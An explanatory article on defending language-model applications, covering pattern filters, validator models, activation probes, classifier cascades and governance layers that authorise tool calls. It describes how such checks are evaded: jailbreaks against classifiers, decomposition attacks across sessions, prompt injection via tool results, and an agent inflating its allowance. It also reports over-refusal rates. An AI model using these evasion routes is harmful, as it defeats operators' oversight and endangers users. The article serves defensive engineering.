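# Layered defences for language-model applications: filtering each request and governing the whole interaction

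## What are the two layers, and what does each one act on?

A language-model application is a program that passes part of its work to a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools and document-search systems. Many of these programs now take actions as well as reply, such as looking up accounts, sending e-mail and moving money. The organisations that run them (operators) usually protect them with two layers. The per-request layer checks each piece of text as it enters or leaves the model. The governance layer is a separate component that decides under written rules whether a consequential action may go ahead, and records the decision.

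In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) similarly divide existing tools into guardrail engines, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, and policy engines, which decide whether a concrete action may execute. In everyday usage, "guardrail" has a looser meaning. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), for example, describes a component that intercepts actions and checks budgets and history before letting them run, which makes it a governance layer despite the paper's title.

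### The parts of an application

In an invented example, a bank's customers dispute card payments through an assistant that can read their transactions and issue refunds. The bank limits refunds to 500 euros each and 1,000 euros per customer per day.

A customer types a *user message*, perhaps saying that a charge looks unfamiliar. The application puts a *system prompt* in front of it, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role and the bank's rules. It may also add *retrieved text* that the software has fetched from elsewhere, such as a page of the dispute policy or the description that a merchant attached to a payment. The model receives all of this as one run of text and produces *model output*. Some of that output is a reply to the customer, and some of it is a *tool call*. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) defines a tool call as output that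 names a tool and supplies its arguments. For the bank, the call names the refund tool and supplies an account, a transaction and an amount. Ordinary software, rather than the model, carries out the call and moves the money. The result is then added to the text from which the model produces its next step.

A *session* is one continuous stretch of exchanges between a customer and the assistant. An *interaction* runs from the customer's first message to the last effect of the work that message started, including tool calls, retries and approvals, so it can outlast the session. For example, a refund that waits overnight for a clerk's approval is still part of the interaction in which the customer asked for it.

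An application in which the model chooses the steps as it runs is usually called an agent. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a run of an agent as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. The same task can produce a different path on every run, and the paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. A developer therefore cannot inspect every possible path before release, so some checking has to happen while the application is running.

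### One message against one interaction

The per-request layer checks one input or output at a time, as it passes. It uses pattern filters, which are fixed rules that match text or structure, and validator models, which are trained models that score text against a written policy. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), input checks can cover tool results and the data an agent keeps in memory as well as what the user typed, while output checks look for harmful content, unsafe code and unsafe uses of tools. Depending on the result, the application lets the text through, blocks it, or removes the offending part and continues.

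The governance layer evaluates a proposed action against the whole interaction. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s\* is the agent's proposed next action, and Σ is a shared store of facts that no single agent's path contains. The function returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the action would break the policy. They expect most policies in practice to be simple threshold rules that return only 0 or 1. An operator uses the layer to settle whether a particular agent, acting for a particular person, may take a particular action now, and the layer produces both a decision and a record of it.

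The two limits at the bank show why the unit of judgement matters. Suppose a customer asks for three refunds of 450 euros on the same day. Each message is polite and ordinary, and each amount is below the 500-euro limit, but the third refund would bring the total to 1,350 euros, above the daily limit of 1,000. A pattern filter could enforce the 500-euro limit by itself, because the tool call contains the amount. It could not enforce the daily limit from the third call alone, because that call does not include the earlier 900 euros. Remembering the current session is not enough either, because the customer could close the chat and open another. The running total has to be kept for each customer across sessions, and in the notation above it belongs in Σ.

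Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested a similar situation with 500 simulated financial transfers, each valid on its own. A policy engine that checked only the current request approved all 500. An engine with the same scoring rules plus a memory of earlier requests let 2 run without intervention, began to escalate after 3 actions and refused after 11. Fernandez writes for the company behind the protocol and designed the workload to show this contrast, so the result is weak evidence of how often real misuse takes this form. The test does isolate the cause, because the two engines differed only in whether they used history. A policy engine without memory would therefore fail at the bank in the same way as a filter.

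*Faramesh* (2026), which proposes its own control layer, distinguishes the mechanisms by what they constrain. It says that filters constrain what the model generates, and that once an output has passed, execution proceeds with no record that anyone authorised it. That seems right for filters on their own. An operator could log their verdicts, but a logged verdict is evidence that a text looked acceptable, not that the assistant had authority to pay out 450 euros.

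Some tools sit between the two layers. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a stateful monitor, which uses earlier messages when it judges the current one. It reads the same messages and responses as the existing filters, but it also keeps a risk score for the whole session and sends an event to the audit log at every turn. The score can contribute to a decision about an action but does not authorise the action by itself.

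Training a model to refuse harmful requests and writing instructions into its system prompt are also common defences, but they belong to neither layer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules* that both act before the model generates anything, making some behaviour more likely without checking what the model actually does. The bank could write the daily limit into its system prompt, and the assistant would probably respect it most of the time, but the prompt could not block the third refund if the assistant ignored the limit.

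### Where the decision happens and where it takes effect

A governance layer has two parts. The *decision point* evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The *enforcement point* holds the action until the decision arrives, then carries out the decision.

The terms "enforcement point" and "decision point" come from computer networking. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) used them for routers that had to decide which traffic could reserve capacity. When the enforcement point in the router receives a message that needs a decision, it forms a request and sends it to the decision point, often on another machine. The decision point replies, and the router accepts or denies the reservation. The enforcement point must contact the decision point even when a request arrives without policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape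 control by leaving it out. This requirement carries over directly to language-model applications.

Older designs put the enforcement point between a user and a resource, such as a file or a database. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it on the tool call, so an agent that is allowed to read an account can still be stopped from moving the funds in it. In Shaw's system, the enforcement point is a small software library wrapped around each tool. Every call goes first to the decision point, which allows it, denies it, or requires a person's approval.

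In a guide to attribute-based access control for the US standards institute NIST, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues base such a decision on the attributes of the requester, the object they want to act on and the requested operation, and in some cases on the surrounding conditions. For the third refund, the inputs would be the signed-in customer and the assistant acting for them, the account, a payment of 450 euros, and the 900 euros already refunded that day.

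### The older ideas behind the design

Three ideas from computer security stand behind this arrangement, and all of them are decades older than language models.

The *reference monitor* comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. On size, Anderson faulted one operating system of the day for having 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A validator model with billions of learned parameters is even further from meeting that requirement, but a rule that compares a running total with 1,000 euros can easily meet it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies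 the idea to agents, with a monitor that releases an action to the tool only after the policy engine has returned an "allow".

*Complete mediation* is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorised, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and they were wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Agents make the principle hard to satisfy. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and by their analysis five of them bypass every control placed outside the core of the operating system. Their test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of these findings rest on analysis of the designs. At the bank, a decision point that guards the refund tool offers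 no protection if the assistant can also run code that writes to the payments database.

According to Teitler's *DeMISTIfying Infosec* (2016), *defence in depth* began as a military strategy, and the US National Security Agency was the first to apply it to network security. The agency's paper, *Defense in Depth*, assumes that even the best products have weaknesses that an adversary will find in time. It recommends placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each a different kind of obstacle and each able to detect an attack as well as resist it. The difference matters because two validator models with similar training may well fail on the same message, while a text filter and a running total are unlikely to fail together.

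### Two kinds of error

A check's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 20 harmful messages and 980 harmless ones, and a filter flags 16 of the harmful messages and 49 of the harmless ones. The filter's miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

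The two rates have different denominators. This filter's false-positive rate was 5%, but 49 of the 65 messages it flagged, about three in four, were harmless. When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages that even a fairly good filter flags are harmless.

An operator can usually lower either the miss rate or the false-refusal rate by making the check stricter or more lenient, but the other rate then rises. Zhang and colleagues report results for a check that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. The check cut the share of successful attacks from 39.4% to 3.3% on a standard set of harmful requests, but raised the share of false refusals from 0.8% to 3.1% on a separate set of prompts for measuring needless refusals. The model already refused many of the harmful requests without the check, so the 3.3% is not the check's own miss rate. The drop in successful attacks to about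 a twelfth of their earlier level is a better measure of the check's performance.

Both rates also depend on what the tester counts as harmful. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 abusive messages has a miss rate of 1% for abuse. The same filter may pass every refund that breaks the daily limit, and a stricter setting would not help, because those requests read the same as permitted ones. The rule on the running total can separate them, and it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. It can still be wrong, for example when the total is out of date, the bank has misidentified the customer, or the limit does not express what the bank intended.

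## How do pattern filters and validator models check a single request?

A customer's message to the bank's assistant passes through several checks before the model receives it, and the model's output passes through several more before it reaches the customer or a tool. Operators generally run the fastest checks first. A fixed rule takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary message, a small trained model takes tens of milliseconds, and a larger model that writes out its reasoning can take several seconds.

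### Fixed rules

Before checking a request, the system *normalises* the text, which means rewriting different forms of the same characters as one form. A card number can arrive with spaces, with hyphens or in the wide digits that some East Asian keyboards produce, and normalising lets a single pattern match all of them. Many systems also strip invisible characters and decode text in standard encodings. Validator models need this step too: *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 of them, found that encoding a harmful prompt made it harder for them to detect. Normalising goes wrong when it removes a difference that mattered, such as the indentation in program code. It also fails to protect the model if the operator checks the cleaned copy but sends the original, because the model then receives text that no filter examined.

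The next filters are regular expressions, which match text patterns such as sixteen digits in a row, and blocklists, which contain exact words or phrases. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls such static filters effective for well-defined patterns like e-mail addresses, company terms and known malicious code, but weaker against sophisticated offensive language and subtle prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the input to make the model follow their instructions. At the bank, a rule for sixteen digits catches card numbers but also some order numbers. Testing the card-number checksum removes about nine in ten of these false alarms, because only one of the ten possible final digits is valid after any given fifteen. Misses are harder to fix, since a customer can disclose the full card number by writing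 it out in words, which the rule does not match.

Personal-data detectors combine such patterns with a trained model that marks names, addresses and other items with no fixed format. They matter most when an outside company hosts the language model, since whatever the customer types then leaves the bank. The bank usually replaces each item with a placeholder and restores the real value later, though FINOS warns that restoring it can expose data. A detector may also mistake a merchant called Martin's for a person and remove the name the assistant needs to find the disputed payment. Search systems often store the documents they retrieve as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Ordinary security tools cannot inspect text in that form, so the bank has to filter its documents before converting them.

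A schema check applies mainly to output. The schema lists the fields that a tool call must contain, with the type and permitted range of each. The bank's refund tool might require an account, a transaction, a currency and an amount between 0.01 and 500. A call fails if the amount is 5,000 or the words "the usual amount". The check takes very little computation and rarely blocks a legitimate call if the schema is right, but it accepts any call that fits the schema, including a refund to the wrong account. FINOS also suggests flagging replies that are unusually long or in an unexpected language, as possible signs of manipulation. The language rule would cause false alarms at a bank with customers in several countries.

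### Validator models

Most makers sell validator models as "guard models". The model returns a label or a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the application acts. Some models learn a fixed list of categories, such as violence or fraud, in training. Others take the policy as text along with each request, so the bank could add its own rule without retraining the model.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter that converts a prompt into an embedding and passes it to a small classifier on the operator's own machine, taking 37.6 milliseconds in all. On a dataset of 30,568 prompts, it caught 95.9% of the harmful ones. But one family of disguised prompts scored so low that detecting them best required a threshold of 0.03, which will usually flag more harmless text as well. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a slower design, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that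 training adjusts) that can reason in writing about each policy before it gives a verdict. It scored about as well as models of 20 to 26 billion parameters, with an F1 of 90.3, but even the faster model in one of the paper's comparisons took 7.45 seconds.

F1 is the figure by which most of these papers rank their models. It combines *recall*, the share of harmful items that a check catches, with *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

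F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter in the earlier bank example caught 16 of 20 harmful messages and flagged 65 messages in all, so its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.38. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.86 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. A published F1 is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a service where harmful messages are rare. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) contains a real example of how a few errors can change precision when harmful content is rare. On 945 model replies, of which 6.5% were harmful, two test set-ups differed by only fifteen false alarms and one miss, but precision was 0.689 in one and 0.568 in the other.

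The leading validator models now have similar F1 scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 84.9 for its own LLaDA-Guard, 84.8 for WildGuard, 83.2 for NemoGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. Their errors differ much more than these scores suggest. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard was right only 77% of the time. *Exstill* (2026) compared models on 72,229 items in six languages, and its own validator scored within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version. That validator flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%, though the validator's maker ran the comparison. Even 9.8% would be far too high for a bank's ordinary traffic, although prompts in public tests are often harder than those customers type.

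Some validator models miss harmful content, while others block too much safe content. In *RealGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 classified 84% of requests correctly but missed 36% of the harmful requests and 47% of the harmful model responses. *TRACE* found that Google's ShieldGemma models and the older Llama Guard 2 blocked large amounts of safe content. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests validators on text, images and sound, the small general model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had a fairly high safety score of 80.3 but a utility score of 34.5, because it classed so many harmless queries as harmful. Two of the three best performers in that benchmark were also general-purpose models with no special training as validators, so an operator may not need a dedicated product.

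Many false alarms come from single words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests for this by comparing refusal rates on ordinary harmless prompts with rates on harmless prompts that contain trigger words. A detector can also score well because it has memorised test data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used injection detector scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen examples. Part of that drop is probably because the second set consists of plain harmful and harmless requests rather than planted instructions. In either case, a detector's score on somebody else's test does not predict its score on a bank's own messages.

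### What the application does with a result

The application can allow a text, block it, *redact* part of it or *rewrite* the offending part. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose output module combines symbolic filters with trained classifiers and corrects responses as well as blocking them. The application can also *escalate* a case to a check that takes more computation or to a person. The bank might redact a card number, rewrite a reply that quotes an outdated dispute deadline, block a threat and escalate a message that may describe fraud.

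The right outcome depends on how likely the check is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers of its Azure service can set severity levels separately for prompts and completions in each category of harm. Text at the "safe" level is labelled but not filtered.

With Anthropic's Fable models, a flagged request can also go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every user request. If they flag a request on offensive cybersecurity or much of biology, an Opus model answers it and the user sees a notice. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

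A fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, so the operator can set a stricter threshold. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers saw higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, and that another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates can all be right because they cover different sets of requests and are not all counted per session. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately blocked very probably harmless biology content as a wide safety margin. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The announcement says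 that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful requests, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

Users may also not be told the outcome of a check. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic plan from June to limit the quality of Fable 5's answers on some AI-development work without telling the user, which was estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic. The current support page lists such work among the areas with a visible fallback. A silent intervention gives an attacker less to learn from, but a customer with a legitimate request cannot report an error they were not told about.

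### Streamed answers

Chat applications usually show an answer while the model is still producing it, one token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) at a time. This *streaming* conflicts with output checks, because a check works best on the complete answer, and by then the customer has read most of it. A late block can stop the rest and clear the screen, but the customer may already have read sensitive information, such as an account number.

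The safest remedy is to hold the whole answer until the check finishes, but this gives up the benefit of streaming. A compromise is to hold each piece briefly. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that buffers one or more chunks of an answer and scans them before sending them on, which adds some delay. Other services stream the answer immediately and cut it off if a classifier flags it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the application then receives the partial text followed by a stop reason of "refusal", and the developer must remove or rephrase the refused turn before the conversation can continue.

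Stopping early saves money as well as limiting exposure. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks an answer sentence by sentence, avoided generating between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe answer on average, depending on the test set. But an early check has less text to judge. Zhang and colleagues compared a single check after 64 tokens with a check after every token. The repeated check acted after a median of 14 tokens, but it refused 5.2% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 3.1% for the single check. The single check does not examine anything after token 64 and never runs on shorter answers.

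*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a model to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are. It reports that this model misses fewer unsafe responses than a comparable one that looks for the point where harm begins. Forecasting can also stop an answer too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two existing streaming validators, one from the Qwen3Guard family, tended to stop answers before that point.

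This delay matters little for tool calls. The customer does not watch the assistant fill in a refund request, so the application can hold the whole call until every check has finished.

### Reading the output together with its input

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are validator models trained on synthetic examples, which Anthropic generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

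That system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Further testing found attacks in which neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself, even though the output was harmful as an answer to that input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input that produced it. The classifier first judges the prompt alone, then re-examines the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives.

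To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to find a single strategy that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that extracted answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). The exchange classifier had a little under half the rate of the separate classifiers but used 50% more computation.

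The counts are so small that, if the two systems were equally strong and every query were an independent try, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Attack times also favour the exchange classifier, but they come from even fewer cases. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifier largely determines the whole system's robustness.

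### Paying for the strong check only when it is needed

The extra compute that the exchange classifier needed led to a cascade, in which a lightweight first classifier checks every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more accurate second one. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a flag leads to a second check and not a refusal, but it must miss few harmful exchanges, because those it passes never reach the second stage.

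In this system the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% of what running the second stage on everything would cost. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or about 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. An operator would save more by halving the cost of the first stage (0.17) than by halving the escalation rate (0.05).

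The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The second stage used a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, and by itself needed three times less compute than the old classifier. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts from rounded inputs. The system remained robust, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

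### Activation probes

The next saving came from the first stage. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*, which it normally discards. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads them. For token t, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The protected model has already done the expensive work. By the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier, which makes it roughly 20,000 times cheaper.

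Training such a probe for streamed text is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and a naive probe would learn to raise its score during that opening. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens the probe already scores highly. The probe is then penalised very little for a low score on a harmless opening, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. They also average the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. Dropping either technique made the probe worse.

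On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A weighted average of the probe's and the second-stage classifier's scores did better than either score alone or an average of the two external classifiers' scores. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

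The combination helps because the two kinds of check tend to fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found a lower correlation between the scores of the probe and an external classifier than between those of two external classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. This is probably because an external classifier has to interpret the text itself, and may fail on a disguised request that the protected model interprets correctly. The probe uses the protected model's interpretation, but it cannot detect anything that the model does not represent in its activations. A separate classifier's knowledge helps in those cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that the two checks complement each other, using a different model. On a standard set of harmful requests, 3.3% led to a harmful release with a Llama Guard 3 output filter, 1.7% with a probe-based check and 0.5%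 with both.

Probes can perform much worse on inputs unlike their training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a probe, a linear classifier on a model's activations, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. In ordinary testing, a malicious prompt outscored a harmless one 99.7% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in training.

Length is another such difference. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) tested probes that look for requests to carry out cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the probes below were trained only on short prompts. The long prompts contained mostly code, often more than 900,000 tokens of it.

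| Check | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe with a sliding window of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

When a probe averages its scores over a million tokens, a harmful request of a few dozen tokens barely changes the result. A better probe averages the scores within each short window and keeps the highest average. Taking the highest score can also produce too many false positives, and one variant flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The windowed probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

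Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the language model. With about 8% of prompts in that middle band, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. That result depends on the weights, which counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini, but the researchers say the probes do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

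### The production system and its results

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, an external exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the verdict combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it act on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier.

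| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

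The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier cascade. The cascade formula explains the eightfold reduction. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the average falls from 0.43 of a unit to little more than the 0.055 used on escalated traffic. Anthropic estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% to the compute used.

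The system flagged 0.05% of production queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the first published system, but its own rebuilt version of the separate classifiers flagged only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design. The 0.05% also includes any queries that deserved a refusal.

There is less evidence on robustness. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but none that produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. At the earlier cascade's rate, the same number of queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one does not show that the final system is stronger than the cascade. The evidence that reading whole exchanges helps is stronger. The three systems that do so had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were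 no stronger than the separate classifiers, a split this favourable to them would occur less than 5% of the time. Both comparisons are approximate because Anthropic changed the questions, the rewards and the protected models during testing.

Faults in the surrounding software can defeat a good classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs acted as jailbreaks during their tests. Serving software processes many users' requests in one batch, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault that filed each probe score by its position in the batch instead of by request. The system then released 878 harmful-test responses that the same policy otherwise refused.

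Attacks on the first-generation classifiers also made the model's answers much worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a later, automated attack that reduced capability by less than 5%. It evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier for biology on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful test prompts, across three Claude models.

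## What can a check on one request not see?

The automated attack on Anthropic's biology classifier succeeded even though the classifier could read the whole exchange. A check can also fail when nobody disguises anything, because the text it reads lacks the necessary information. This can happen in four ways in an application like the bank's: a harmful task is spread over several harmless-looking requests, an instruction arrives in a tool result, the user is not allowed to take the requested action, or a limit depends on a running total.

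### Four blind spots

In a *decomposition attack*, someone divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. At the bank, a fraudster could ask a series of questions about how disputes work, each of which an honest customer might ask, and use the answers together to prepare false claims. An exchange classifier, which checks each question with its answer, would find nothing wrong with any pair. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026) reports that spreading work over sessions in this way succeeds across subject areas and model families. It recommends tracking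 what each user has got the system to produce over time, instead of looking for bad intent in one conversation.

Prompt injection is a different problem, because the meaning of an instruction depends on who wrote it. "Send the refund to my other account" is an ordinary sentence in a customer's message, but it is an attempt to redirect money when it appears in a merchant's description of a payment, which the assistant also reads. *ToolFence* (2026) therefore gives the model that approves its tool calls the source of every value in the call: the user's request, the output of a named tool, or the agent itself. A value from the user counts as strong support for the call, while a value from a tool needs more care because the user may never have asked the agent to look it up.

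A request can also be harmless in itself but not permitted for the user who makes it. For example, only the account holder may ask for the last ten transactions on a bank account. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) attaches permission labels to the user, the query, the tools and the retrieved context, because whether a request is allowed depends on all of them. In *KAIJU* (2026), a gate sends the tool, its parameters and the user's name to an outside service that holds the organisation's permissions, so the same tool can be allowed for one call and blocked for the next.

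Instead of checking permissions, some guardrails score how strongly outside text influenced the agent's choice of action. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), one such score flagged 18 of 48 unauthorised actions at a threshold that raised no false alarms on 96 harmless cases. Other thresholds caught more but also flagged harmless actions that the user had authorised.

Most obviously, a check on one request cannot enforce the bank's daily limit, because the third refund request contains no record of the earlier 900 euros. Operators have the same problem with their own spending on models. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one remedy, a gateway that keeps a daily, weekly or monthly spending counter for each user and model.

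Even with a counter, two refund calls that arrive together may both pass if each reads the total before the other has changed it. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the largest amount an action could use before the action starts, then records the actual amount afterwards. If it cannot determine whether the action happened and has no better measurement, it counts the maximum. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another also transfers part of its allowance, so the two cannot both use it. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance by handing work over.

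### Why a better classifier does not remove them

A classifier of single messages gives the same score whenever it receives the same message. Suppose one message sometimes belongs to a harmful task and sometimes comes from an ordinary user, and the classifier flags it a fraction x of the time. On those messages,

false-positive rate = x, and miss rate = 1 − x

The two rates add up to 1 for every classifier. More training data or a larger model can change x, but not the sum. To catch 90% of the harmful occurrences, the bank would have to flag 90% of the honest ones as well. The filter in the earlier bank example did much better only because harmful and harmless messages usually differed in their text.

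A similar limit applies to checks on single actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that the verdicts on separate actions cannot by themselves determine whether a run keeps to a rule about the whole run, such as one on the mix of actions an agent takes or how deeply it delegates work. Its example is Fernandez's protocol, the one whose memory stopped most of the repeated transfers. It compares each request with a fixed set of rules, so every request can satisfy those rules while the run drifts away from behaviour the operator would accept.

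Violations of some policies can't be detected even from a complete record of one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) examines purpose rules, which require that what an agent discloses not depend on data its task does not entitle it to use. Suppose the bank's assistant handles two disputes that are identical except for the customer's salary, and writes a different message to the merchant when the salary is high. Each message may be acceptable by itself, and only comparing the two runs shows that salary made a difference. The paper proves that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never flags a compliant run detects none of these violations. In a constructed example, nine language models approved almost every action when they saw one action at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs.

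### Judging the agent's action

More context should therefore help, but a monitor also has to look for the right thing in it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this by comparing 17 monitor configurations on 6,219 transcripts of agents at work. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks and others contain instructions planted in tool results. The set also includes harmless counterparts and cases where the agent refuses. Most configurations were general language models prompted to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolded, and three used the validator models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

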